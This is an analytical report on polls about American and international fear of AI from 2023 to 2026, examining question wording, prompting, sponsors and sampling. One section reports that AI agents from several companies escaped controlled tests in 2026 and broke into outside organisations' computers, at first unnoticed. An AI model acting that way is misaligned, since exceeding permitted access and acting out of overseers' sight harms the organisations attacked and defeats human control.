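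| Good or harm | 9% expected more good than harm, 41% more harm than good (Monmouth University, January 2023) | 48% expected more good than harm, 31% more harm than good (Elsey and Moss, April 2023) |
| Chance that AI causes extinction | Median answer of 1% for the next hundred years (Public First, March 2023) | Median answer of 15% by 2100 (Rethink Priorities, June 2023) |

It's hard to believe that the share of people who saw AI as the greatest threat really fell from 50% in 2017 to 4% in 2023, since AI improved enormously in that time. The two polls asked different kinds of questions. Morning Consult used a prompted question, which names the danger before asking about it, so people could agree without thinking of any other threat. Elsey and Moss had respondents choose from a list, and 42% chose nuclear war. Climate change, asteroids and pandemics also came ahead of AI. The 4% leaves out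 anyone who would have ranked AI second.

YouGov's second poll showed the effect of prompting within a single interview. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and concern rose to 46% for AI and 66% for nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned about its end. Naming a cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

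A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some of the 46% for AI probably reflects the same willingness to say yes to any frightening suggestion, but that can't explain the whole figure, since AI scored 21 points higher than aliens.

#### Concern is not the same as probability

Elsey and Moss suspected that people understood YouGov's word "concerned" in several ways. Some might have been rating how likely extinction was, others how terrible it would be, and others how anxious they felt. YouGov's results support this. In its April poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one.

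Polls that asked how likely AI was to end humanity also disagreed. YouGov found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely, twice the 22% that Elsey and Moss found for the next 50 years. YouGov set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of any future date. The time limit matters, since extending it from 10 to 50 years raised Elsey and Moss's own figure by 13 points. They also offered "only slightly likely" as an answer, which let people say the risk was small but real.

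Numerical answers were no more stable. Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest, so unsure respondents who chose an answer near the middle of the list would have ended up close to 1%. Rethink Priorities' June survey found a median of 15%, but it also asked about the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which may have made respondents think about the danger.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's real estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction must be much lower than 15%, because they consider several other threats more serious. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the chances of each cause should add up. If AI had a 15% chance of being the cause and four other causes were each more likely, the total would be over 75%, and few people seem to expect that. The argument assumes that people's estimates add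 up in this way, which YouGov's results give us reason to doubt. It is more likely that most respondents had no number in mind before they were asked.

#### People who don't know

In the 2018 survey, 18% said they did not know how very capable machines would turn out for humanity. When Monmouth's interviewers asked about the threat to the human race, they did not offer "don't know" as an answer and recorded it only if a respondent volunteered it, which almost nobody did. Public uncertainty had probably not disappeared. People who have to answer without having an opinion often pick a moderate option such as "somewhat worried", and pollsters then count them among the worried.

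Dropping undecided respondents from a result also raises the share who agree. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% agreed and 17% were unsure, so agreement among those with an opinion was 73%. A July poll by Harvard CAPS and Harris offered no middle option, and 74% said AI could be dangerous while the other 26% said the fears were overblown.

#### Introductions and earlier questions

Pollsters usually define AI before asking about it, but their definitions differ. Pew Research Center described it as designed to learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. Monmouth University spoke of "computers being able to think for themselves". Elsey and Moss thought this phrase might have made people imagine a hostile agent, which could help explain why so few of Monmouth's respondents expected more good than harm. If so, this is the closest the 2023 polls come to evidence that people fear AI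 more when it sounds autonomous. The evidence is weak, because Monmouth also used telephone interviews, a different sample and fewer answer options.

In its second April poll, YouGov tested whether introductory text changed support for a six-month pause in some AI development. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% with no introduction, 61% with a sentence about the technology leaders who had signed the open letter and their fears, and 60% with that sentence plus the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but with only about 330 people per version, the experiment could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 7 points.

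The first April poll also included the sentence about the letter, and it found 69% support, 8 points more than the second poll found with identical wording. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The two polls asked different questions beforehand, and the letter was more recent news during the first poll. Either difference could have affected the answers more than the introduction did.

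In YouGov's first poll, people had already read about "profound risks to society and humanity" before they gave their view on extinction, and critics complained that this pushed them towards concern. YouGov changed the order and got 46% again. So the level of concern was fairly stable as long as YouGov asked about concern, and switching to likelihood, a time limit or a forced choice brought the figures down.

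#### Who answered

The polls also disagreed about which Americans were afraid. In Monmouth's survey, 61% of people aged 55 or over were worried about the threat to the human race, compared with 46% of those under 35. YouGov found the reverse, with 60% of adults under 30 concerned and 30% of those 65 or older. The subgroups are small, but chance alone would not explain the reversal.

Question wording could explain the polls' disagreement about age only if it affected old and young people in opposite ways. A difference in who took part seems at least as likely an explanation, since one pollster called random phone numbers and the other surveyed online volunteers. Claims about which generation feared AI most in 2023 are suspect, even when the polls' national totals are similar.

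#### Sponsors with a cause

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute said in its launch announcement that it wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. YouGov did the interviews, so there is no particular reason to suspect the sample. The institute's influence came from choosing the questions and deciding how to present the answers.

The institute announced that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. According to AI Impacts, the question was about concern, and 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. Three of the four answers expressed concern, whereas only two of Monmouth's four did. If the institute had counted only people who were very or extremely concerned, its headline figure would have been 43%.

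The announcement was careless in other ways. It gave two figures, 83% and 86%, for the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. It also reported that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, but these numbers seem to come from different questions. The split was 72% to 12% on the plain question and 82% to 8% on the one asked after people had read brief arguments.

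Three surveys in the summer of 2023 asked people whether they agreed with the extinction statement. In June, 55% agreed in YouGov's own poll and 59% in one by Rethink Priorities. In July, 70% agreed in the institute's poll. YouGov also ran the fieldwork for the institute's poll, so the panel probably does not explain the gap between 55% and 70%. The institute surveyed voters rather than all adults, and its questionnaire contained many other questions about the dangers of AI.

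Still, readers can't tell from a sponsor's cause which way a poll's results will lean. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities may also have an agenda, but Rethink Priorities published the lowest figures on extinction of any pollster in the first table. A poll's wording and answer scale are a better guide to how far its numbers can be trusted.

### How many people actually felt afraid?

People can believe that AI is dangerous without feeling afraid of it. Dreksler and colleagues distinguish what people think about a subject from how they feel about it, and the vast majority of survey questions on AI have measured what people think. Three pollsters came closer to measuring fear in 2023, again with very different results.

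In the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's July poll, 55% of voters agreed with the sentence "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence" and 39% disagreed. In May, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters for their reaction to AI in their own words. The pollsters classed only 16% of voters' reactions as afraid, scared or dangerous, although this was one of the most common reactions. Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. They estimated that 28% of adults worried a fair amount or more, and that fewer than one in ten worried a lot.

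The lower figures are probably the better guide to how frightened people were. Agreeing with a ready-made statement about fear takes almost no effort, while someone who is really frightened should mention it unprompted. Elsey and Moss also checked whether people were hiding their fears to avoid seeming foolish, by asking respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said so themselves. The gap might reflect some embarrassment, or people may have overestimated how worried others were.

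In Elsey and Moss's statistical model, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry about it daily, and belief in extinction was a weaker predictor. They suggested that people find it easier to picture losing a job than the end of humanity. This worry is real, but most readers of a headline about 61% of Americans would take it to mean something else.

AI also had low salience, meaning that it didn't readily come to mind or matter much to people compared with other issues. According to AI Impacts' overview, fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue. In a Fox News poll, 56% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, which placed it only 13th among 16 issues. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute acknowledged, in the same announcement as its 76% figure, that AI was less salient than other political topics,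 and attributed this to AI's moderate effects up to then.

Reuters likewise reported that crime and the economy ranked higher. The comparison with the economy is reasonable, since 82% were worried about a recession. For crime, Reuters used the 77% who supported more police funding, which doesn't measure worry.

### What people posted on Reddit and Twitter

Social media posts have an advantage over poll answers because they are unprompted. Two research teams collected posts from the months before and after AutoGPT's release, but neither team treated agents as a separate topic or measured how many posts expressed fear.

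*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 33,912 Reddit comments from 388 forums, written between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. The researchers found the discussions by searching for keywords such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "LLM" and "artificial intelligence". A program grouped comments with similar meanings into 232 topics, and the researchers named the largest ones by hand. They had the model behind ChatGPT label each comment positive, neutral or negative. On 200 comments that two researchers had also labelled, the model scored 0.7 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

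The largest topic was whether AI is conscious or intelligent, with 1,488 comments, or about 4% of the total. Job automation came tenth with 581. Neither agents nor human extinction was among the ten largest topics, which together made up 29% of the discussion. In one sample comment, the writer complains that AutoGPT isn't really usable and that ordinary ChatGPT usually gives better results for less money.

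A negative label is also weak evidence of fear. One of the researchers' examples of negative sentiment is a comment dismissing AI as "just another marketing buzzword". Its writer distrusted AI because it seemed too stupid, which is nearly the opposite of fearing it will take over.

Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, started with 462,980 tweets that carried the hashtag #ChatGPT, posted between 5 December 2022 and 10 June 2023. They removed duplicates, advertisements and tweets from the most active 1% of accounts, which they treated as bots, leaving 314,645. A language model trained on tweets classed 35% as positive, 46% as neutral and 19% as negative. The negative share fell from 22% in December to 14% in the first ten days of June. The researchers checked the model against 1,000 hand-labelled tweets and found that it probably undercounted negative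 ones.

Apart from AI and ChatGPT in general, the most common topics were education, Google's rival chatbot Bard, search engines, OpenAI, marketing and cybersecurity. Tweets about cybersecurity and jobs were more negative than positive, so people did express worries, but mostly about misuse and work. Almost half the tweets fitted none of the program's topics, and some of those may have been about agents. Still, if AutoGPT had alarmed many people tweeting about ChatGPT, the share of negative tweets would probably have risen rather than fallen.

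These posts came disproportionately from people interested in technology. A fifth of the Reddit comments came from r/singularity, a forum about the idea that technology will soon transform everything, and seven technology forums supplied at least 46%. Even the forums that Qi and colleagues classed as non-technical included one devoted to the future. Among tweets whose author's occupation was known, about one in seven came from people in computing and mathematics. People who add #ChatGPT to a tweet are also probably more interested in the product than most people are, and many are promoting something. Both studies leave out people who had never heard of ChatGPT, or who disliked the subject and avoided it.

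### How much of the fear came from AutoGPT?

Concern about AI rose sharply in 2023. Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. The last survey had more than 11,000 respondents, so chance can't explain the 14-point jump. The share who had heard a lot about AI also rose, from 26% to 33%.

AutoGPT appeared in the middle of that period, but so did GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, and ChatGPT was only two weeks old at the time of the December survey. No poll can now separate these causes. Some of the change began too early for AutoGPT to have caused it. Monmouth had already recorded more existential worry in January, and GovAI found in early 2023 that 91% of Americans thought AI required careful management, up from 84% in the 2018 survey.

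The timing of YouGov's two polls allows a rough test of ChaosGPT's effect. AI Impacts dates the first to 3 April, two days before the ChaosGPT video, and the second ran from 7 to 11 April, as the first news reports were coming out. Concern about AI ending the human race was 46% both times, which rules out a large, immediate shock. The test is otherwise weak, because YouGov had changed the earlier questions and most people were unlikely to have heard of ChaosGPT within a few days.

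Later figures changed little. Rethink Priorities repeated its question about daily worry in June, after the extinction statement, and the share who worried a fair amount or more was about 3 points higher than in April, a difference close to what chance alone could produce. In YouGov's polls, support for a six-month pause was 58% in April, 56% in June and 58% in August. If the public had become steadily more frightened as news of agents spread, support for a pause should have grown.

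A pollster could have tested the effect of agents by describing a chatbot to a random half of respondents and a program like AutoGPT to the other half, then asking everyone the same question. No survey in AI Impacts' catalogue is known to have done this. Without such an experiment, the best guess is that AutoGPT had little direct effect on public fear in 2023, because so few people knew about it. It may have had an indirect effect by alarming some of the scientists and campaigners whose warnings did reach the public, but the polls cannot measure that.

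## How worried is the public now that agents do act on their own?

On questions that pollsters have repeated for years, Americans were about as worried about AI in mid-2026 as they had been in 2023. In September, after several AI companies admitted that their agents had got into other organisations' computers during tests, about two thirds of adults said there was at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the same month, 64% said AI was developing too fast, but 63% had already said so in February. An October survey suggests that worry did grow during the year, with sharp increases in worry about AI's effects on schools and the environment. Adults under 30 have become much more negative about AI since 2023, which the national totals partly hide.

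### What reached the public in 2026

According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a controlled test in the summer of 2026 and broken into the computers of another firm, and that at first neither company had noticed. Between late July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic said its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

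The incidents were closer to loss of control than ChaosGPT was, because nobody had asked these agents to attack a real company. An owner can stop an agent only after noticing what it is doing, and OpenAI did not notice at first.

In September, people inside the companies began to warn publicly about AI. A researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", according to Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay asking the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%, Reuters reported. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's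 *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

These warnings had a far larger audience than AutoGPT did. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of adults said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In March 2023, 62% had heard little or nothing about ChatGPT. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, so the true September figure may well be lower. That figure also covers only the calls for a slowdown, and we don't know how many people had heard about the break-ins. Any reaction in the September polls could be to either or both.

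### What the September polls asked

Politico published its poll on 16 September, and Reuters and the Associated Press followed with theirs over the next three weeks. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results of the Associated Press's joint poll with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question, in short | Result | Reported by |
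|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September; over 2,000 adults | How great is the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two thirds at least "moderate", including 17% "almost certain"; 22% very small or none | Landymore |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September; 1,277 adults, online, ±3 points | Is AI having a positive or a negative impact on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive | Reuters |
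| Reuters/Ipsos | Same poll | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% not far enough | Reuters |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults, probability panel, ±2.9 points | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly | Labow |
| AP-NORC | Same poll | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important | Fortune |

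Politico's result is the most dramatic. Landymore's headline described it as a majority who are "terrified", but the poll doesn't show that because it asked about likelihood, not fear. "Moderate" is also vague, so one respondent may have meant a 5% chance and another 40%, and both would count towards the two thirds.

The answers about what to do suggest that many people did not hold the belief very firmly. In the same poll, two thirds saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, but 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development. At least 18% or so of all adults therefore saw such a chance but did not back a pause. Some of them may have thought a pause would fail or would hand the lead to China. Others probably preferred a milder measure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.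 In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad.

Harris and Trump voters differed less in how much risk they saw than in whether they supported a pause. Landymore reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain". A pause had the support of 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. Only 26% of adults dismissed the industry's warnings as a marketing stunt. Landymore concluded that the public was mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying", which slightly overstates the result, because some of the other 74% may have had no opinion.

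The 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were judging the companies, and people can think OpenAI should do more about safety without expecting a disaster. On a separate question, 73% also said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first.

AP-NORC's question about human control has a similar weakness, since few people are likely to call human control unimportant. But respondents did distinguish between goals. About as many gave high importance to protecting American workers as to human control, while only about half did so for technological innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*. Either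 concern could lead someone to tell a pollster that human control is important.

The 39% figure for people who saw a negative impact depends heavily on the choices Ipsos offered. In that September poll, half of the respondents were unsure or did not answer. A month later, Ipsos asked a similar question for ABC News and the Washington Post, and 57% said AI was bad for society while 42% said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). The negative share was 18 points higher than in September, and the positive share was 31 points higher. If opinion had not changed much in between, most of the people who were unsure in September leaned towards "good" when they had to choose. This is evidence against the view that the public has already made up its mind against AI.

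### Did fear rise?

Reuters reported that the share who saw a negative impact had risen from 36% in August to 39% in September, "the highest level" since the question began in March. The August figure probably comes from the poll of 21–24 August, for which Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults. For two separate samples, the 95% margin on the change between them is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

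The 3-point rise between the two Ipsos polls, from 36% of 1,215 people to 39% of 1,277, has a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 6.8, and weighting makes that range slightly wider. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight. Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point rise.

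The record high adds little evidence that opinion changed. If Ipsos asked the question every month from March to September, it had seven readings, and the latest would be the highest one time in seven by chance alone. The poll is consistent with no change, but also with a jump of 6 points in a month, which would be a large reaction to the news.

A less publicised survey found a fall of the same size as the Reuters/Ipsos rise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to have a negative impact fell from 42% in February–March to 39% in June–July. Annenberg also uses a probability panel, and it asked the same question both times. With about 1,300 people in each survey, this fall could also be due to chance. The Reuters/Ipsos rise is no better evidence that fear is growing than the Annenberg fall is that fear was shrinking a few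 months earlier.

The questions about pace also show no obvious jump in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for 17–23 February, months before the disclosures. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in a poll of 9–11 May. AP-NORC's 64% in late September falls between them. The pollsters used different wording and panels, and Pew recorded 16% as not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. These figures therefore can't rule out a small rise, but most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before they could have read about the escaped agents.

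An older poll question comes closer to the fear of autonomous AI. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 67% of Americans in August 2025 said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023 had found the same share with nearly the same wording, even though agents went from looping uselessly to doing real work in the 27 months between the polls. Perhaps most people had never based the belief on what agents could do, so better agents gave them no reason to revise it.

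#### The longer series

Pew Research Center and Gallup have each asked the same question for several years, so their results are a better guide than two polls a month apart. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, with the latest figure coming from a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026.

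| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

After the jump between 2022 and 2023, national concern stayed within 2 points for three years. From 2023 to 2026, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. It is unclear why the older group became less concerned. They may have got used to the technology, but young adults use chatbots a great deal and should have got used to it too.

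Gallup and Bentley University poll Americans on whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share who answered more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level. In 2026, most people (52%) chose equal amounts, and only 9% chose more good.

Gallup's 2025 figure was well below its 2023 level, while Pew's was almost unchanged. By mid-2026, both series showed the country as a whole about as negative as in 2023. They also showed similar trends among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, with 11 of those 17 points added in the last year. In 2023, polls by Monmouth University and YouGov had produced opposite results on whether old or young people were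 more afraid. Pew's random sample that year matched Monmouth's result, with a 19-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults, but that gap has since shrunk to 4 points.

Neither series measures how people reacted to the escaped agents. Pew finished its interviews in June, before Anthropic's disclosures, and Semafor had reported Gallup's figures by July. The rise among young adults therefore began before the September warnings, and concern about work is a more likely cause. From 2025 to 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

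#### The October survey

*Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) provides the best evidence of a rise in worry. Pew interviewed 5,273 adults from its probability panel on 12–18 October, after the incidents and the calls for a slowdown, and found more people worried that AI was moving too fast. The sample was about four times the size of the Reuters/Ipsos one, so sampling error is a much weaker objection here.

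The incidents may have added to a general feeling that AI was going too fast, but they can't have been the only cause of the rise in worry. Park reports sharp increases in the shares who expect AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years, and young adults drove both. An agent that breaks into a company's computers gives people no new reason to worry about either. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that data centres had become a political issue before the November elections and that about two thirds of adults opposed building more.

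#### Has belief in extinction grown?

Whether worry about the most extreme danger, human extinction, has risen or fallen depends on which polls are compared. Politico's two thirds looks like a threefold increase on the 22% that Elsey and Moss found in April 2023. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, in a poll for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Compared with YouGov's 44% in April 2023, that looks like a fall of more than a third.

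Neither comparison is sound, because the pollsters asked such different questions. The summer's news can't explain much of the gap between The Argument's 27% in June and Politico's two thirds in September, because many people would accept "a moderate chance" but reject "likely". If Monmouth repeated its 2015 and 2023 question about "the existence of the human race", the result would be more useful than any of these comparisons. There is no sign that support for a pause has grown. Politico found 48% support for an outright pause, below the 56% to 58% that YouGov found for a six-month pause during 2023, although an outright pause is a bigger step to support.

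### Worry without priority

AI was still a low priority for voters in the summer of 2026. In The Argument's poll, 6% named it as one of their top two issues. Jain points out that a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction yet did not rank it as an important issue. Voters who thought extinction likely were barely more likely than others to put AI in their top two. They made up 27% of all voters, and if 25 of those 27 points left AI out, about 2 points included it, or roughly 7% of the group. Among everyone else, the share was about 4 points out of 73, or 5%.

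In late August, after the first disclosures, Ipsos asked what the most important problem facing the country was. The economy came first with 22%, followed by threats to democratic values with 13% and corruption with 11%. The published results had no category for AI. Anyone who named it was presumably counted under "Other", which got 7% in total, though someone worried about losing work to AI could also have chosen the economy. In 2023, fewer than 1% called AI the most important issue. That share may have risen since, but AI is still far from the top of the list.

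One explanation is that people say "likely" to a pollster without really expecting to die. Another is that they think nothing can be done. Theusch told the Associated Press that AI was going to evolve and that he had no way to control it. People also have little reason to vote on the issue if they think neither party will help, however frightened they are. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of it.

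These polls came before the calls for a slowdown, so AI may have mattered more to voters by November. The September results would fit that, but none of the pollsters that month asked people to weigh AI against other problems.

### How other countries differ

Americans are gloomier about AI than most of the world. The best comparison comes from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises the results. Across all 30 countries, 52% said products and services using AI made them nervous, slightly more than in 2024, and 59% said such products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55%. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have been nervous about AI products and still thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

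North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents were nervous. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more people were excited than nervous, even though over 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Parts of Europe also became more positive. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France.

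Trust in government may account for part of the difference. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey, just below Japan with 32% and Hungary with 33%. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. People who believe that the authorities will deal with a dangerous product have less reason to worry about it. Japan is a reason for caution about this explanation, though, because trust there is almost as low as in the United States and the country is not known for strong opposition to AI. The American figure is also uncertain. When Pew asked in the spring of 2025 whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 44% of Americans said they did and 47% said they did not.

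According to Stanford, another international online survey of AI over-represented city dwellers and educated people in some poorer countries. Ipsos's sample probably did too, which would make those countries look keener on AI than they are. The phrase "products and services using AI" is also mild, and probably made people think of chatbots and shopping sites. Someone in Jakarta might be happy with both and still dislike the idea of an agent that runs unattended.

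India had the sharpest change of any country. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 points, while the share who were excited rose by only 2. India is also among the heaviest users of AI at work. In a separate 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, more than 80% of Indian employees said they used it regularly. Nervousness in India has grown among people who already use AI, as it has among young Americans.

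## Do people fear the agent itself, its users or the loss of work?

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so many people have this fear and still worry more about human misuse. Respondents could not choose job loss, which was the top concern in the largest survey that included it. Few people mention AI acting on its own when they describe the dangers in their own words, although most say they worry about it when asked directly.

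### What the forced choice hides

The survival question measured how concerned people were (38% very, 35% somewhat, and 25% not so concerned or not at all), while in the question about agents they ranked two dangers. If 73% were concerned about survival and 52% put misuse first, at least 25% of adults must have done both (73 + 52 − 100). These answers don't conflict, because someone can believe that an agent might one day wipe out humanity and still expect a terrorist or a government with AI to do terrible harm sooner. People could also fear for human survival without thinking of agents at all, for example because they expected somebody to design a virus with AI.

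The 73% is 18 points above what Monmouth University found with a similar question in January 2023. Some of that may be a real increase. But two Ipsos polls taken a month apart in autumn 2026 also differed by 18 points on whether AI was bad for society, so a gap this size between different pollsters isn't strong evidence of a change.

A forced choice also does not record how strongly people feel. Suppose someone would rate their worry about misuse at 9 out of 10 and their worry about agents at 8. Quinnipiac counted this person the same as someone who would rate them 9 and 0. The 52–33 split could have come from a public almost unanimously worried about agents, or from one in which most people never think about them.

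The true figure could also be below 33%, because people who feared neither danger could still pick one. Only 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Since 25% were unconcerned about survival, at least 11% of adults were unconcerned but still picked a danger.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm". The poll shows that more people put misuse first, not that people worry about it much more. The 19-point lead is solid, since even with only 500 respondents, the margin of error on the gap between the two answers would be about 8 points.

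The two answers also overlap. ChaosGPT fits both, because an anonymous user set its goal and the program chose the steps. An agent that a criminal sends to break into bank accounts would also fit both. The agents that got into other companies' systems in 2026 are a clearer case of AI acting alone.

In a poll published on 18 September, people did not have to choose a single worry. CBS News reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that another worry about the models was even more common. Since more than half of the public held each worry, some people must have held both. Quinnipiac's 33% is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans fear agents.

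People may want much the same safeguards whether they fear the agent itself or its users more. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A safety test can look for both harmful behavior by the agent and ways users could misuse it, so people can support testing without deciding which danger is worse.

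### Rating each fear separately

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid for the largest survey of this kind. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025, months before the companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems. Respondents flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic counted every rating except the lowest as "worried".

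By that generous definition, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about "cognitive dependency" (people losing the ability to think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than AI "going rogue" and destroying civilisation, which came last at 27%, according to Anthropic's chart as reported by The Decoder.

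In Anthropic's survey, 73% were not worried about rogue AI, and ten months later 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. The news in between may explain part of the difference, but answers to the questions that pollsters repeated in those years never shifted by anything close to 46 points. The methods probably matter more, since Anthropic's respondents had to pick the danger out of a long list, while Quinnipiac asked people about it directly. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is also much easier to agree with than the destruction of civilisation.

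Anthropic has an interest in the result, because an AI company can argue that its product is safe in the right hands if people fear criminals more than the AI itself. But Anthropic also published unfavourable results. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest share for any institution in the survey, and it is hard to see how an AI company benefits from job loss being the top fear. Sampling error, at about 0.6 points, is too small to be a concern. Anthropic influenced the result mainly by choosing which fears to list. An agent deleting someone's files or spending their money might have ranked well above the end of civilisation if it had been listed.

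A much smaller study suggests that the wording of such items matters. For the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M., in *Study Report*, described an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job loss. Three of the other concerns involved AI acting with little human direction, and they ended up far apart:

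- Fully autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets, came 6th.
- People ceding more and more control to AI came 7th. The study's examples included the algorithms that decide what people watch on YouTube.
- Superintelligence, an AI far beyond human abilities that gains the power to shape civilisation, came 13th.

People were more concerned about AI acting on its own when the example was something that already exists. There were too few respondents for the difference between 6th and 7th place to be meaningful, and only the top three concerns stood clearly apart from the bottom 12. Even the low-ranked concerns, including superintelligence, averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), except for the suffering of AI systems.

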